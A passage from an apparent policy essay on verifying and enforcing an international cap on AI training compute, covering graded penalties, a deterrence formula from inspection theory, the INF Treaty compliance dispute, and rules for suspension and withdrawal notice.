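|---|---|
| A wrong declaration that the government corrects when asked | A corrected declaration within 30 days and an extra inspection |
| Repeated errors, or delays in admitting inspectors | The operator switches off the chips in question until inspectors have checked them |
| A forbidden run by a company acting alone | The host government closes the site, prosecutes, and deletes the model while inspectors watch |
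| A forbidden run that the government ordered or concealed | Other members stop supplying chips, impose sanctions and may suspend their own obligations |

Parshall borrows a formula from inspection theory to show how strong the threat must be. A state that weighs only gains and losses will cheat if it thinks its chance of being caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty).

If a state would gain four times as much from successful cheating as it would lose from the penalty, inspectors need at least an 80 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If it would gain 99 times as much, they need 99 per cent. Raising the target from 95 to 99 per cent in the sampling example takes about 460 checks instead of 300, which is feasible. But the formula assumes that a state loses its gain when it is caught. A state that expected superintelligence to put it beyond punishment would care only about finishing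 its training run before being caught, so inspectors must find the run before it ends.

Disputes over compliance can be hard to settle without inspections, as happened under the INF Treaty, whose inspection rights expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The treaty's joint commission met twice about the matter without resolving it. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container, but American officials did not attend, saying that a display could not prove the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August. Its withdrawal did Russia little harm, because Russia could now build such missiles openly.

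Withdrawal is an even weaker penalty for breaking a compute cap, because a victim that withdraws joins the race it wanted to avoid. Suspending only part of the agreement makes it easier to restore. For example, the United States could resume training at up to twice the cap while inspections continued, then stop once China closed the forbidden site.

Members will still want the right to leave. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. In that time, a large declared site could complete six forbidden runs of 10^26 operations each. An AI agreement should therefore keep the cap and the inspectors in place until the notice period ends, and treat any earlier attempt to remove them as a breach.
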